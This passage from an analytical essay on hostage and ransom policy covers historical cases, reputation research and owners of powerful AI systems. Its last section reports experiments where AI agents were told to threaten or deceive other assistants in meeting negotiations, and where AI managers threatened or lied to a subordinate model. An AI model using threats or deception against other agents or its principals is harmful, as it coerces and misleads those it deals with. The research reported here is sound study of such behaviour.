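- In February 2025, under President Donald Trump, Russia freed the teacher Marc Fogel, and the United States returned a Russian convicted of a financial crime.

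In March 2025 Trump's envoy also talked directly with Hamas, the Palestinian group that was holding hostages in Gaza.

Nixon's sentence has therefore outlasted ten presidents, partly because they have narrowed its meaning. A terrorist group that wants cash from the American government should still expect a refusal, while a state that imprisons an American can expect to bargain. This policy is more specific than the slogan and perhaps more believable, but it also fits the pattern that Snyder and Borghard found, in which leaders keep a public commitment by finding cases it doesn't cover. A refusal that exempted "exchanges" or "detentions" would have the same weakness as a ban that names only "ransoms".

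### Israel's exchanges

Israel's stated policy against giving in has had much less effect on what its governments do. In 1985, under Shimon Peres, it released 1,150 prisoners for three soldiers captured in Lebanon, or about 383 per soldier. Benjamin Netanyahu, then a diplomat, later condemned that exchange in print. In 2011, as prime minister, he agreed to free even more prisoners per soldier. Faure (2015), in *Negotiating Hostages with Terrorists*, reports that Israel gave up 1,027 prisoners for one soldier, Gilad Shalit, who had been held for five years. One of the freed prisoners, Yahya Sinwar, later planned the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

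While Shalit was still a captive, the defence minister asked a committee under Meir Shamgar, a former president of the Supreme Court, to propose limits on future exchanges. The committee reported in January 2012, after Shalit had come home. Most of its report was secret, but according to the Israeli press, the limits would have allowed the government to release only a few prisoners for each living captive. No government made them binding. Announcing them during the negotiations would have been cruel, and perhaps dangerous for Shalit. Once he was free, no crisis forced a decision, and ministers may have preferred not to restrict what they could do in the next one.

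On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies took about 250 people into Gaza. Their families formed a joint organisation within days and held weekly rallies in Tel Aviv. That November, RAND's *To Secure Release of Hamas's Hostages, Empathy Isn't Enough* (2023) described the pressure on Israel's leaders as tremendous and noted that most hostages in past crises had survived because somebody made a concession. In a truce later that month, Israel released 240 prisoners and Hamas freed about 80 Israelis. Under an agreement in January 2025, Israel released more than 1,500 prisoners in return for 33 hostages, eight of them dead. In October 2025 Hamas released the last 20 living hostages, and Israel released nearly 2,000 prisoners and detainees.

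Israel gave up fewer prisoners per hostage in these agreements than it had for Shalit, but it also agreed to stop fighting and to withdraw from parts of Gaza. From 2024 onwards, polls repeatedly found that most Israelis would go further and accept an end to the war in return for all the hostages.

The majority still had to wait more than a year for such an agreement. Two parties in Netanyahu's coalition opposed concessions and threatened to leave the government, and one did leave in January 2025 over that month's ceasefire. These parties could bring him down at once, whereas the public might not get a chance until the election due in October 2026. Pressure from the American government, not just from the families, helped bring about the final agreement. The delay suggests that a leader listens first to the people who can remove him soonest. Public pressure can undo a refusal, but a smaller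 group can keep it in place if it can punish the leader sooner.

### Britain's refusal across governments

Britain is the best example of a refusal that outlasted the leaders who made it. Faure describes it as the only country still applying a policy of not negotiating, although the reporter Callimachi counted a few others that didn't pay. Neither Labour nor Conservative governments paid. Al-Qaeda's North African branch killed the British hostage Edwin Dyer in 2009, when Labour's Gordon Brown was prime minister, and ISIS beheaded Alan Henning in 2014, under the Conservative David Cameron. Jenkins's figures also show little change after 2000 in the share of kidnappings of Britons that ended in a concession, though they include concessions by people other than the government.

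Faure calls the human cost outrageous and thinks a British passport could become something like a death certificate, yet the policy survived. One plausible reason is that few British voters expected to be in Dyer's or Henning's position. In Israel, which conscripts most of its young people, a captured soldier could be almost anybody's child. Britain's steadiness may therefore have depended less on its institutions than on how few people could imagine themselves as the hostage's family. If so, it is weak evidence that Britain would also refuse if someone threatened a British town.

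A refusal written into law may not last either. Faure reports that Colombia made it a crime to pay a ransom and banned negotiation over hostages when kidnappers were seizing thousands of people. The ban lasted only a few years. A government can also become firmer without a new leader. West Germany gave in to a demand to release prisoners in 1975, then refused a similar demand in 1977, under the same chancellor, when the industrialist Hanns Martin Schleyer was kidnapped.

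### Whether a reputation belongs to the leader or the state

Even if a successor intends to keep the policy, threateners have to believe it. The successor inherits a reputation for firmness if it belongs to the state, but if it belonged to the previous leader, the successor has to earn it again, perhaps by letting hostages die.

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, tested this on 1,804 Americans recruited online. Each read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether its current leader had been in charge then, how much control the leader had over foreign policy, and the balance of military power. The participants then estimated how likely A was to stand firm this time.

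On average they put the chance at 80 percent if A had stood firm before and 35 percent if it had backed down, so A's record made a difference of 45 points. When the leader had complete control of foreign policy, the difference was 51 points if he had been in charge during the earlier disputes, but only 28 if he was new. A change of leader therefore removed nearly half the effect of the record. When leaders had very little control, it removed about 16 points. In a second experiment, which described a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran, a change of leader removed only 11 points when Iran's leader was powerful and 5 when he was weak.

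The formula for deterrence gives a rough idea of what such a loss could mean. Suppose that a threatener judges credibility as the participants in the first experiment did, and that a change of powerful leader moves the estimates for a state that has always stood firm and one that has always backed down towards each other by equal amounts. The firm state then has a credibility of about 0.83 under its old leader and 0.72 under the new one. If a concession is worth 1,000 dollars, the old leader deters everyone who would lose more than about 205 dollars by carrying out the threat, while the new one deters only those who would lose more than about 400. The credibility of the state that has always backed down rises from 0.32 to about 0.44. An owner with a history of paying might therefore want a new leader, but that alone won't deter many people.

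Other researchers think reputation depends more on the leader. Lupton (2021), in *Reputation for Resolve*, argues that new leaders build reputations separate from those of their predecessors and countries through what they say and do. But in one of her experiments, described in the chapter *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, a state's reputation and its interest in the dispute still affected how people judged a new leader. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argue that a leader's choices at home may shape his reputation abroad as much as his foreign policy does. A new leader could therefore show firmness before anyone seizes a hostage, for instance by refusing to yield in a damaging domestic dispute.

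These experiments are limited because they tested ordinary people reading a short scenario, not kidnappers. Renshon and his colleagues expect real leaders to reason the same way, but more carefully. However, they acknowledge historical work that found little sign of statesmen judging opponents by their past behaviour. In that work, leaders looked at an opponent's power and what it had at stake. If threateners do the same, a long record of refusing does little to help a human-centred owner, because what it has at stake makes people doubt its refusal.

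A change of leader also gives threateners a reason to test the policy. Renshon and colleagues cite earlier research in which rivals were more likely to challenge new leaders. A threatener who already holds hostages can simply wait for one. Suppose that an owner's present leader would never give in, that there is one chance in four each year of a new leader, and that one new leader in three would give in. If a threatener can hold his hostages for five years, as Shalit's captors did, the chance that nobody gives in is

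(1 − 1/12)⁵ ≈ 0.65.

That is just below the two-thirds needed to deter Alice, even though the current leader is completely firm. Waiting can also hurt the threatener, since the next leader may be more dangerous. Iran released its American hostages on the day Reagan took office, and 71 percent of Americans told pollsters that Iran had been afraid of dealing with him.

### Which owners of AI are most exposed

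Nobody has studied how threateners judge the owners of powerful AI systems, so any ranking of those owners is an inference from the record of governments. The most exposed owners are probably elected governments threatened with the loss of something most voters could imagine losing themselves, because their leaders face both public pressure and regular replacement. But their institutions limit what each leader can do, so more of their reputation should pass to the next leader.

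A company can change its leader faster than a country can. Its board can dismiss the chief executive overnight, its shareholders can replace the board, and its staff can refuse to work. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the board had left. A threatener who held the employees' families or their town hostage could hope for a similar revolt, although the OpenAI dispute did not involve extortion.

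Shareholders are harder to predict. If they don't care about what is under threat, they will treat a ransom as a business cost and want the company to pay whenever that is cheaper than refusing. But a pension fund with shares in hundreds of companies might vote to refuse because paying one ransom could encourage threats against the others, just as a legislature might refuse in order to protect later victims.

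A founder who owns everything has no voters or directors to fear, so he is the owner best protected from public pressure. But his affections are as strong as anyone's, and Reagan's case suggests that a leader can give way after meeting the families even with no election to lose. The founder's reputation is also the least likely to survive him. Renshon and colleagues' experiments imply that people attach a record to whoever had control, and he had all of it. His heirs would inherit the AI systems, the monastery and the town, but perhaps not much of his credibility, so a threatener might wait until he dies.

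The least exposed owner is probably a trust whose charter forbids concessions and whose trustees serve long, overlapping terms and can't be dismissed by the people they protect. No single departure would change its policy, and threateners would have less reason to study each new trustee. The American record shows, though, that a determined leader can get around such rules. In November 1985, Weinberger's staff warned that the missiles couldn't legally go to Iran without notice to Congress, and that splitting them into smaller packages to avoid giving notice would be a clear violation. Weinberger passed on the warning and kept objecting, but he supplied the weapons when Reagan overruled him.

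An AI agent with fixed instructions wouldn't have to obey as Weinberger did, and it wouldn't retire. But if its owner can override it, a successor will normally inherit that power. The threatener then has to consider everyone who might hold it while his hostages still have value, including people the current owner has never met.

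## What happens when a refusal is tested

An owner that has committed to refusing threats will sometimes receive one anyway, no matter how steady its leaders are. It then has to accept the risk of a terrible loss, give in, or find some course in between, and others who might threaten it will be watching what it does.

### Why threats still arrive

A refusal deters only people who know about it, believe it and want a concession. A new gang may never have heard of the policy, and an experienced one may seize the wrong person.

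Others know the policy and doubt it, often with good reason. In 2013 the G8 leaders "unequivocally" rejected paying ransoms to terrorists. *The Policy Works Until it Gets Personal*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that many governments still paid for citizens held by Islamic State. *Negotiating with Terrorists* (Neumann 2007) gives examples of governments that talked to groups they had publicly shunned. Britain kept a secret channel open to the Irish Republican Army even after a mortar attack in 1991 nearly killed the whole cabinet. Talking isn't conceding, but a threatener who learns about secret talks may wonder whether there were secret concessions too. *Four Myths About Ransoms* reports that jihadists often cite the Bergdahl exchange as proof that the United States will give in.

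Some threateners want the harm itself, and they make up a larger share of those who remain when a refusal deters the others. Suppose 100 groups could threaten an owner. Ninety want money, and ten want to destroy something whatever the owner does. If a refusal deters nine in ten of the groups that want money, nine of them still make threats, as do all ten of the others. Ten of the 19 remaining threats then come from groups that no concession would stop, compared with ten of 100 before.

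*Terrorism: A Model of Intimidation* (Ghosh, Gratton and Shen, 2013) studies a government and a terrorist group that are each unsure how determined the other is. The government may be "tough", meaning it never concedes, and the group may be "fundamentalist", meaning it attacks until it gets its way. Otherwise, each side weighs what it stands to gain and lose. The more likely the government seems to be tough, the less likely the group is to begin attacking. In this model, a reputation for refusing is valuable only for preventing the first attack. A group that attacks despite that reputation is probably fundamentalist, so a government that isn't tough can then expect to do no better for having seemed tough.

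### Whether a government should let hostages die

Kavka's paradoxes are about whether a good person could intend to do something terrible. Once captors hold someone, a leader who intended to refuse has to decide whether to follow through.

Howard (2018) argues in *Kidnapped* that a state's duty to protect its citizens from murder obliges it to pay ransoms to terrorists unless it has a strong enough reason not to. In his view, the risk of encouraging future kidnappings isn't strong enough. Complicity is a better reason, because a state that pays shares responsibility for the serious injustices its money funds. He concludes that paying is wrong unless the state can offset its contribution to those injustices. The Conversation's *Paying ransom for hostages is sometimes the right thing to do* defends a similar presumption in favour of paying. It draws on Thomas Hobbes, the 17th-century philosopher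 who thought the basic purpose of civil society was to keep people alive.

People who judge policies by the number of lives saved often reach the opposite view. The World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014) argues that ransoms have armed militants who then killed others, so paying is likely to lead to more deaths than it prevents. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen made a related argument while Somali pirates were holding a Danish couple and their three children. He accepted that refusing to pay did serious harm to people, but thought that paying did more because it encouraged piracy.

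About 4 percent of hostages from countries other than the United States and Britain have been murdered. Suppose that future hostages would face the same risk, and that paying a ransom now would save someone who would otherwise certainly die. The ransom would have to cause more than 25 further kidnappings before it led to more hostages' deaths than it prevented. If the hostage had only a one in five chance of dying without the ransom, the threshold would be five. Howard's low opinion of the argument about future kidnappings therefore looks reasonable when the hostage is almost certain to die, but less so otherwise. However, the calculation leaves out the people the captors kill using what they buy with the ransom, and those deaths concern Howard most.

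His objection also depends on who is making the threat. Giving in to a terrorist group helps it murder people, whereas giving in to a rival that cares only about growth may just help it build factories. That would be a loss but not an injustice, unless the rival used the factories to threaten someone else.

Critics of strict refusal have suggested compromises. An essay in The New York Review of Books defends paying in particular cases but not as an official policy, which would advertise to terrorists that kidnapping works. But kidnappers also learn from what governments do, so a series of exceptions would soon look like a policy. *Four Myths About Ransoms* recommends small payments that cover the captors' costs of taking and guarding the hostages and let them save face. A kidnapper who expected only to recover his costs would have no reason to take hostages. But it is hard to hold to that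 price, because an owner who would pay 50 for someone's life would surely also pay 60.

### Whether people who care can do it

Pessimists about refusal often say that a policy that seemed sensible in the abstract becomes unbearable when the victim is someone people can identify. When the toddler Jessica McClure was trapped in a Texas well, the public sent her family more than $700,000, which could have protected hundreds of other children through preventive health care. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, use her case to introduce two experiments on whether people care more about a particular victim even if they know nothing about him.

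In the first experiment, students began with ten dollars each, and half of them then lost the money in a draw. Those who kept theirs could share it with one of the losers, whose number they drew. Students who drew the number before deciding how much to give gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it just afterwards gave $2.12. None of them ever learned who the person was. In the second experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh could donate part of five dollars towards a house for a poor family. They gave $2.93 on average if they read that the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 if they read that it would choose later.

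If that is right, an owner will care more about hostages as soon as captors take them, before anyone sees a photograph. But larger studies have not found the effect. *Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which 3,671 people chose between keeping more money and helping a child in need. In one, the researchers had either already picked the child or would pick one later. In the other, some participants also learned the child's name, age and nationality and saw a photograph. Neither change made people more generous when they knew how their choice would affect the child.

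Another well-known study, *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), reported that teaching people about their bias towards identifiable victims made them give less to those victims and no more to anyone else. Maier and colleagues repeated this research in 2024 and found no bias to begin with, according to FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in an online record of replications.

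The case against refusal doesn't depend on this effect. The chance of losing somebody is small before anyone takes hostages and large afterwards, and that difference alone can change the best decision, even for an unbiased owner. The experiments also involved strangers and small sums, so they reveal little about how a minister would decide when a friend is held hostage. Governments that have had to make that decision provide better evidence.

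### West Germany over Lorenz and Schleyer

On 27 February 1975, three days before an election in West Berlin, the left-wing group Movement 2 June kidnapped Peter Lorenz, the conservative candidate for mayor. It demanded that the city free people arrested at a demonstration, and that six other prisoners be flown abroad with 20,000 marks each, accompanied by Heinrich Albertz, a pastor and former mayor. *Nur eingeschränkte Krisenbereitschaft* ("Only limited readiness for crisis") (Dahlke, 2007) reconstructs the government's response from its files.

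Klaus Schütz, the Social Democratic mayor whom Lorenz was trying to unseat, argued most strongly for an exchange. He could hardly have stayed in office if his rival had died. Helmut Kohl, Lorenz's friend and the national leader of his party, also wanted an exchange. Schütz's coalition partners in Berlin, the Free Democrats, opposed one until their national chairman put pressure on them. The police union also objected because it feared imitators. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt kept his opinion to himself for a long time.

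Officials at the interior ministry listed six arguments for giving in and four against. One of the four was that a state must sometimes put the general interest before one person's. But the officials seem to have given more weight to the thought that the state would have to give in to some later kidnapping anyway, and Lorenz would then have died for nothing. This argument uses time inconsistency as a reason to concede. Officials who expect their successors to give in have little reason to refuse, and if every government reasons this way, none will refuse.

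The government gave in. One of the six prisoners declined to go, and the other five flew to South Yemen with Albertz on 3 March. Lorenz's party had won the most votes, but Schütz stayed in power through a coalition. The kidnappers released Lorenz unharmed on the night of 4 March.

The officials' prediction was wrong. In April the Red Army Faction (RAF), another left-wing group, seized the West German embassy in Stockholm and demanded the release of 26 prisoners. Schmidt refused, and the attackers murdered two diplomats. *To the limits of the constitutional state* (Kraushaar, 2017) reports that all five prisoners freed for Lorenz committed further crimes, including murder, and that Schmidt was determined not to repeat the exchange.

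On 5 September 1977 the RAF kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the employers' federation, and murdered his escorts. It demanded the release of 11 prisoners, including its leaders. DW's *Hanns Martin Schleyer* (2017) recounts that this time the government and the opposition agreed from the start to refuse. Leaders of all the main parties sat on a crisis committee that had no basis in the constitution. The government imposed a news blackout and rushed through a law that cut the prisoners off from their lawyers.

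Schleyer's son asked the Federal Constitutional Court to order the exchange. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 October 1977* (1977) affirmed that the state has a duty to protect every human life, but left the choice of means to the government. The judges explained that the state must also protect its citizens as a whole. If the constitution fixed the state's response in advance, they reasoned, terrorists could foresee it and the state would be unable to protect anybody.

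The judges were surely right to reject a fixed duty to pay. Their reasoning applies much less well to a fixed duty to refuse, because a refusal protects people only if threateners can foresee it. The ruling left Schmidt free to refuse but did not commit later chancellors to do the same.

By then four hijackers working with the RAF had seized a Lufthansa airliner, the *Landshut*, to increase the pressure. They shot its captain. On 18 October a German police unit stormed the aircraft at Mogadishu, in Somalia, and freed the passengers in seven minutes. The RAF's leaders killed themselves in prison, and the kidnappers murdered Schleyer. Within days of the kidnapping, a policeman had identified the flat where they first held him, but his report was lost.

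The Federal Chancellor's official biography, *Helmut Schmidt (1974–1982)*, credits Schmidt's resolve with protecting the state from further harm. Kraushaar thinks any decision would have been wrong in some way, and notes that Schmidt later admitted sharing responsibility for Schleyer's death. The RAF went on murdering officials and businessmen until the early 1990s, but it didn't try to trade hostages for prisoners again. The refusal may have ended that tactic, but the rescue at Mogadishu and the deaths of the leaders the RAF most wanted to free could explain the change just as well.

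Schmidt's case shows that a leader can let a hostage die whom he could have saved. But he had help that many leaders lack, because the opposition shared the decision and nobody could win votes by blaming him for it. The parties had also decided together in 1975, when they agreed to give in, so sharing responsibility seems to make both refusing and giving in easier.

### Italy over Moro

On 16 March 1978 the Red Brigades, an Italian left-wing group, kidnapped Aldo Moro in an ambush in Rome and killed his five bodyguards. Moro was a former prime minister and the president of the ruling party, the Christian Democrats. He was on his way to parliament to support a new government that would depend on Communist votes, an arrangement he had done much to bring about. His captors eventually demanded the release of 13 prisoners.

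Moro's own colleagues refused. Prime Minister Giulio Andreotti ruled out an exchange, and the Communists firmly supported him. Moro's family begged for one, as did Moro himself, who wrote dozens of letters from captivity arguing that the state should save him. His party replied that a man in his position couldn't be expressing his real views. Bettino Craxi, the Socialist leader, looked for a middle way, such as pardoning a prisoner and presenting it as the state's own act of mercy. Pope Paul VI publicly asked the Red Brigades to free Moro without conditions. On 9 May, after 55 days, police found Moro's body in the boot of a car in the city centre.

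Aldo Moro's colleagues refused to give in, though hardly any hostage could have mattered more to them. Their refusal did less for Italy's reputation than one might expect. The Red Brigades kept killing, and in 1981 they kidnapped Ciro Cirillo, a much less important Christian Democrat from Naples. They released him after somebody paid a ransom, in a deal that involved a local crime boss and members of the secret services. The party denied having negotiated. Moro's colleagues had treated his case as a test of the state, with the whole country watching. Cirillo's case attracted less attention, which made it easier to pay.

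### The Netherlands after Rotterdam

Both of these refusals cost one hostage's life. In May 1940 the Dutch army had to decide what to do about cities.

Germany invaded the Netherlands on 10 May and expected to win quickly. Four days later Dutch troops were still holding the northern part of Rotterdam, and Hitler ordered his forces to break the resistance immediately. The German commander outside the city threatened to destroy it unless it surrendered. The Dutch commander, Colonel Pieter Scharroo, sent the ultimatum back because nobody had signed it. The Germans supplied a signed one with a new deadline, but their bombers attacked before it expired. They killed more than 800 people and made about 80,000 homeless, and the resulting fire destroyed most of the old centre. Scharroo surrendered the city that afternoon.

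The Germans then threatened to bomb Utrecht in the same way. The queen and her ministers had left for London the day before, so the commander-in-chief, General Henri Winkelman, had to decide. He announced that evening that the army would lay down its arms everywhere except in the province of Zeeland. The Luftwaffe did not bomb Utrecht, and the government in London used the navy and the colonies to continue the war.

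Winkelman was already losing and no Allied army could reach him in time, so he might have surrendered within days anyway. The attack on Rotterdam also had a military purpose, because Dutch troops were blocking the way through the city. The message about Utrecht was closer to a pure threat, and it shows how threats against a city differ from threats against a hostage.

The most important difference is that a city can be destroyed a piece at a time. A kidnapper who kills his only hostage to prove he is serious has nothing left to bargain with, but someone who threatens a country's cities can burn one and still hold the rest. In the earlier example, an owner values its town at 400 and a threatener demands 30. If the owner thinks there is only a 1 in 20 chance that he will carry out the threat, its expected loss from refusing is 20, which is less than the demand, so it should refuse. Suppose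 the threatener then destroys one district worth 50. If the owner now thinks there is an even chance that he will destroy the remaining 350, its expected loss from refusing is 175, and he can demand far more than 30.

Giving in to a threat against a city also achieves less than paying a ransom. A kidnapper who releases his hostage gives up his power over that person, but after a payment the same bombers can still reach the city. The owner can expect the same demand again unless the threatener also disarms. Winkelman avoided repeated demands only by giving the Germans everything they wanted, all at once.

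The loss of lives and the loss of heritage are both permanent, but people can sometimes escape an attack that destroys their city. The Dutch had moved Rembrandt's *Night Watch* out of Amsterdam before the invasion, though they couldn't have moved the streets of Rotterdam. Builders later restored that city's burned-out medieval church, but most of the old centre around it is gone for good. An owner who thinks a restored building is nearly as good as the original has much less to fear from threats against buildings than one who doesn't.

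### How one answer affects the next threat

Each test also gives later threateners evidence about the owner. Suppose that 40 percent of owners are firm and always refuse, while the rest are soft and refuse 30 percent of the time. A threatener who knows nothing else about an owner puts the chance of a refusal at

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58.

That is below the two-thirds needed to deter Alice, who demands 1,000 dollars and whose button costs her 500 dollars to press. She gains 130 dollars on average by making the threat, so she makes it.

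If the owner refuses, it is more likely to be firm. The probability that it is firm rises from 0.40 to 0.4/0.58, or about 0.69, and the credibility of its next refusal rises to 0.78. Making the same threat again would then cost Alice an average of 174 dollars. If the owner gives in, it can't be firm, so the credibility of its next refusal falls to 0.30 and the next threat would gain Alice an average of 550 dollars.

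| Refusals so far, with no concessions | Chance that the owner is firm | Credibility of the next refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

One refusal deters Alice. It takes two to deter someone whose button costs 100 dollars, and four if the button costs 10 dollars. An owner of things that are cheap to destroy may therefore have to lose four of them before threateners leave the rest alone. A single concession brings the figure back to 0.30, however many refusals came before it.

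Others also have to hear about the refusal. *Funding Terrorism* (Dutton 2016) records that after the British hostage Edwin Dyer was murdered, Gordon Brown said Dyer's death strengthened Britain's "determination never to concede". The statement was partly an attempt to use his death to help protect other Britons.

The example assumes that owners never change, but West Germany did. Schmidt gave in over Lorenz in 1975 and then refused twice. Because of that concession, a threatener who used the table would have put the chance of a refusal over Schleyer at 0.30, which was far too low.

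It also assumes that soft owners ignore the effect of their answers on later threats. A soft owner who understood the table would sometimes refuse just to look firm. David Kreps and Robert Wilson analysed this kind of bluff in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), using Selten's story of the firm whose threats of price wars nobody believes. They added a small chance that the firm prefers fighting, and found that even a firm that doesn't will fight early on to keep rivals unsure which kind it is.

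To apply their method to Alice's figures, suppose that everyone knows how many threats are still possible and that a soft owner always gives in to the last one. While three or more threats remain, a soft owner would refuse so often that nobody makes one. When two remain, it would refuse one time in three. Including refusals by firm owners, the overall chance of a refusal is then 0.6, just low enough for the threats to begin.

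Bluffing protects soft owners early on, but it makes refusals less informative. If soft owners refused as often as firm ones, a refusal would leave the chance that an owner is firm at 0.40, and the owner would have accepted a loss without looking any firmer.

For a bluff to make sense in this simple version, avoiding one later demand must also be worth more to the owner than the extra loss from refusing now. With a demand of 30, that is true only if the threatened harm is below 60. A soft owner would therefore bluff to protect its reputation when the threat is to the bridge, which it values at 35. It would have to expect many more threats before it risked the old quarter, which it values at 100, or the town, which it values at 400.

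### Between refusal and surrender

An owner whose refusal is tested can often do something other than refuse or give in. Rescue is the most attractive alternative, because it saves the hostages and leaves the threatener worse off than a plain refusal would. Rescuers must know where the hostages are and be able to reach them before the captors can kill them. Schmidt's government rescued the passengers at Mogadishu but did not find Schleyer in time. Rescue is seldom possible for a city within range of bombers or an archive that a hidden program will erase.

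Delay gives the police time to search and may wear the captors down. *Helmut Schmidt and Lufthansa 181*, an account on the travel blog Live and Let's Fly, reports that the hijackers at Mogadishu extended their deadline by eight hours after hearing that West Germany would meet their demand to release prisoners. The promise was false, and the assault team used the time to get into position. But this trick is hard to repeat. The next hijackers will want to see the prisoners before they extend a deadline, and they may not believe a government that intends to deal.

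An owner can also offer something different from what the threatener demanded. Neumann distinguishes concessions on a group's political aims from concessions on its members' own fate, such as an amnesty. He would let a government discuss the members' fate directly with the group, but leave political changes to wider talks that the group joins with an electoral mandate. He would also wait until the group had permanently stopped using violence. This approach suits a long insurgency better than a kidnapping with a deadline. But a kidnapper who has lost hope of a ransom may still accept a safe way out, and the prospect of escape is a weaker reason to kidnap someone than the prospect of money.

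Paying secretly undermines a refusal because the threatener always knows about the payment. He is the person most likely to make another threat, and he can also tell his friends. Secret payment is still tempting because it saves the hostage and seems to leave the refusal intact, since it is hidden from the voters and allies whose opinion matters to the leader.

An owner may keep its word and refuse, but somebody else may pay instead, and the threatener cares only about getting the money. If a government is certain to refuse but there is a 40% chance that a family, an employer or another country will pay, the threatener has only a 60% chance of getting nothing, and one like Alice will go ahead. A city that millions of people love has many possible payers, and an owner can't commit them all to refusing.

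Payers can at least keep the price down. *The economics of kidnapping and ransom insurance* (2017), a blog post about research by the economist Anja Shortland, explains that rich victims who pay quickly raise kidnappers' expectations and encourage more kidnappings. Insurers will have to cover those later cases too, so they try to prevent quick payment of large ransoms. Like a government, an insurer has to consider future victims, but it bargains slowly for a lower price instead of refusing to pay, and the hostage remains captive in the meantime.

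## How current AI agents respond to threats

Researchers can threaten the same AI agent thousands of times and count how often it gives in, whereas a government may face only a few serious tests of its refusal in a generation. The agents tested so far run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can also negotiate and operate software. An owner who wants such an agent to refuse to give in needs to know whether it would keep a rule against paying when pressed to make an exception. The experiments provide only indirect evidence of this, because they mostly measure what agents do without such a rule.

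### Whether agents give in when nobody has forbidden it

To build surrogate goals into language models, Oesterheld and colleagues needed models that gave in to some threats and resisted others. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others gave in even to pointless threats, such as a threat to waste money on something the victim doesn't care about. Strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones.

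Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models' training text explains this. A character in a story who threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread probably has some reason to think the other person would mind, so a model may predict that the threat will work. Anyone could extort money from the owner of an agent that reasoned this way, using a threat that cost almost nothing to carry out.

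By default, the models never gave in to threats, but a longer prompt changed that. Oesterheld and colleagues told them that giving in is sometimes rational, and that they should ignore silly threats but always give in to highly effective ones, such as a kidnapper demanding 50,000 dollars for a child. The models then gave in to some threats and not others, which suited the experiment. The change also shows that a model's default refusal does little to make its owner's refusal believable, since the owner can rewrite the prompt.

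In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a negotiation between two AI assistants, each trying to schedule a meeting for its own user. They told one assistant, the attacker, to win its user's preferred slot using a particular method. In the runs with threats, they also gave it tools to penalize the other assistant. Six models played the attacker against three target models, with about 100 runs for each pairing and method. An attacker that negotiated fairly won the preferred slot only 2.7 percent of the time.

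| What the attacker was told to use | Won the preferred slot | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Threats | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |

Whether the threats were worthwhile depends on what the attacker could have got without them. Smith and colleagues scored the preferred slot as 1, an acceptable slot as 0.5, and a costly slot or no meeting as 0. Compared with settling for an acceptable slot, an attacker gained 0.5 if the target conceded and lost 0.5 if negotiations broke down. By the formula for deterrence, threats would have left attackers worse off on average if targets had held out more than half the time. The targets held out about 45 percent of the time, so the attackers averaged about 0.54, barely more than the 0.5 they would have got by settling for an acceptable slot every time.

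The targets differed widely around that average. Most of the breakdowns involved Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. If each target had the same number of runs, Sonnet must have held out in more than two-thirds of its own, and the other two, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 mini, in no more than about a third of theirs. A threatener who knew which model he faced should therefore have threatened only the other two. Sonnet didn't refuse outright, but tended to offer a compromise slot, which the attacker turned down.

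These figures probably overstate how often the targets would have held out. Smith and colleagues stopped the runs with threats after eight turns instead of twelve, and with four more turns some of the breakdowns might have become agreements. Nearly a third of the runs in the middle row contained no threat, because two of the six attackers were Claude models, which expressed a threat in only 21 scheduling runs between them. The stakes were also tiny, since the worst outcome was something like a bad review and a missed meeting.

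*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, by Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), describes a similar difference between developers. They put an AI manager in charge of a subordinate model that refused to do a task. Unlike the other developers' models, Anthropic's neither threatened the subordinate nor lied about the result. Such restraint might make threats rarer if every developer trained for it, but someone who wants to make threats can choose a model that lacks it.

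Deception worked better than threats in the scheduling runs and led to far fewer breakdowns. An agent that resists threats well might therefore still pay a forged invoice or obey a message that only appears to come from its owner. A lock that checks where the money is going would offer some protection against both.

### Whether an instruction about threats sticks

Oesterheld and colleagues' main experiment tested whether a model could follow an unusual instruction about threats. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. A model passed if it gave in to the burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

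They tried four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples, taught the model to answer burning threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step method called the model separately to detect a burning threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

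Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was close behind, and the simple prompt was far worse. To measure the match, Oesterheld and colleagues averaged the squared difference between the two probabilities of giving in across the scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about three percentage points.

They also checked for side effects in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house with cash inside.

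| Method | Match with the response to ordinary threats | Typical change in behavior when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Closest | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | Just over 5 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Much worse | More than 10 points |

A rule against paying threateners could also make the agent slower to pay court fines or heed safety warnings. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming paper on a related problem, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, by Karbing, Torr and Hammond.

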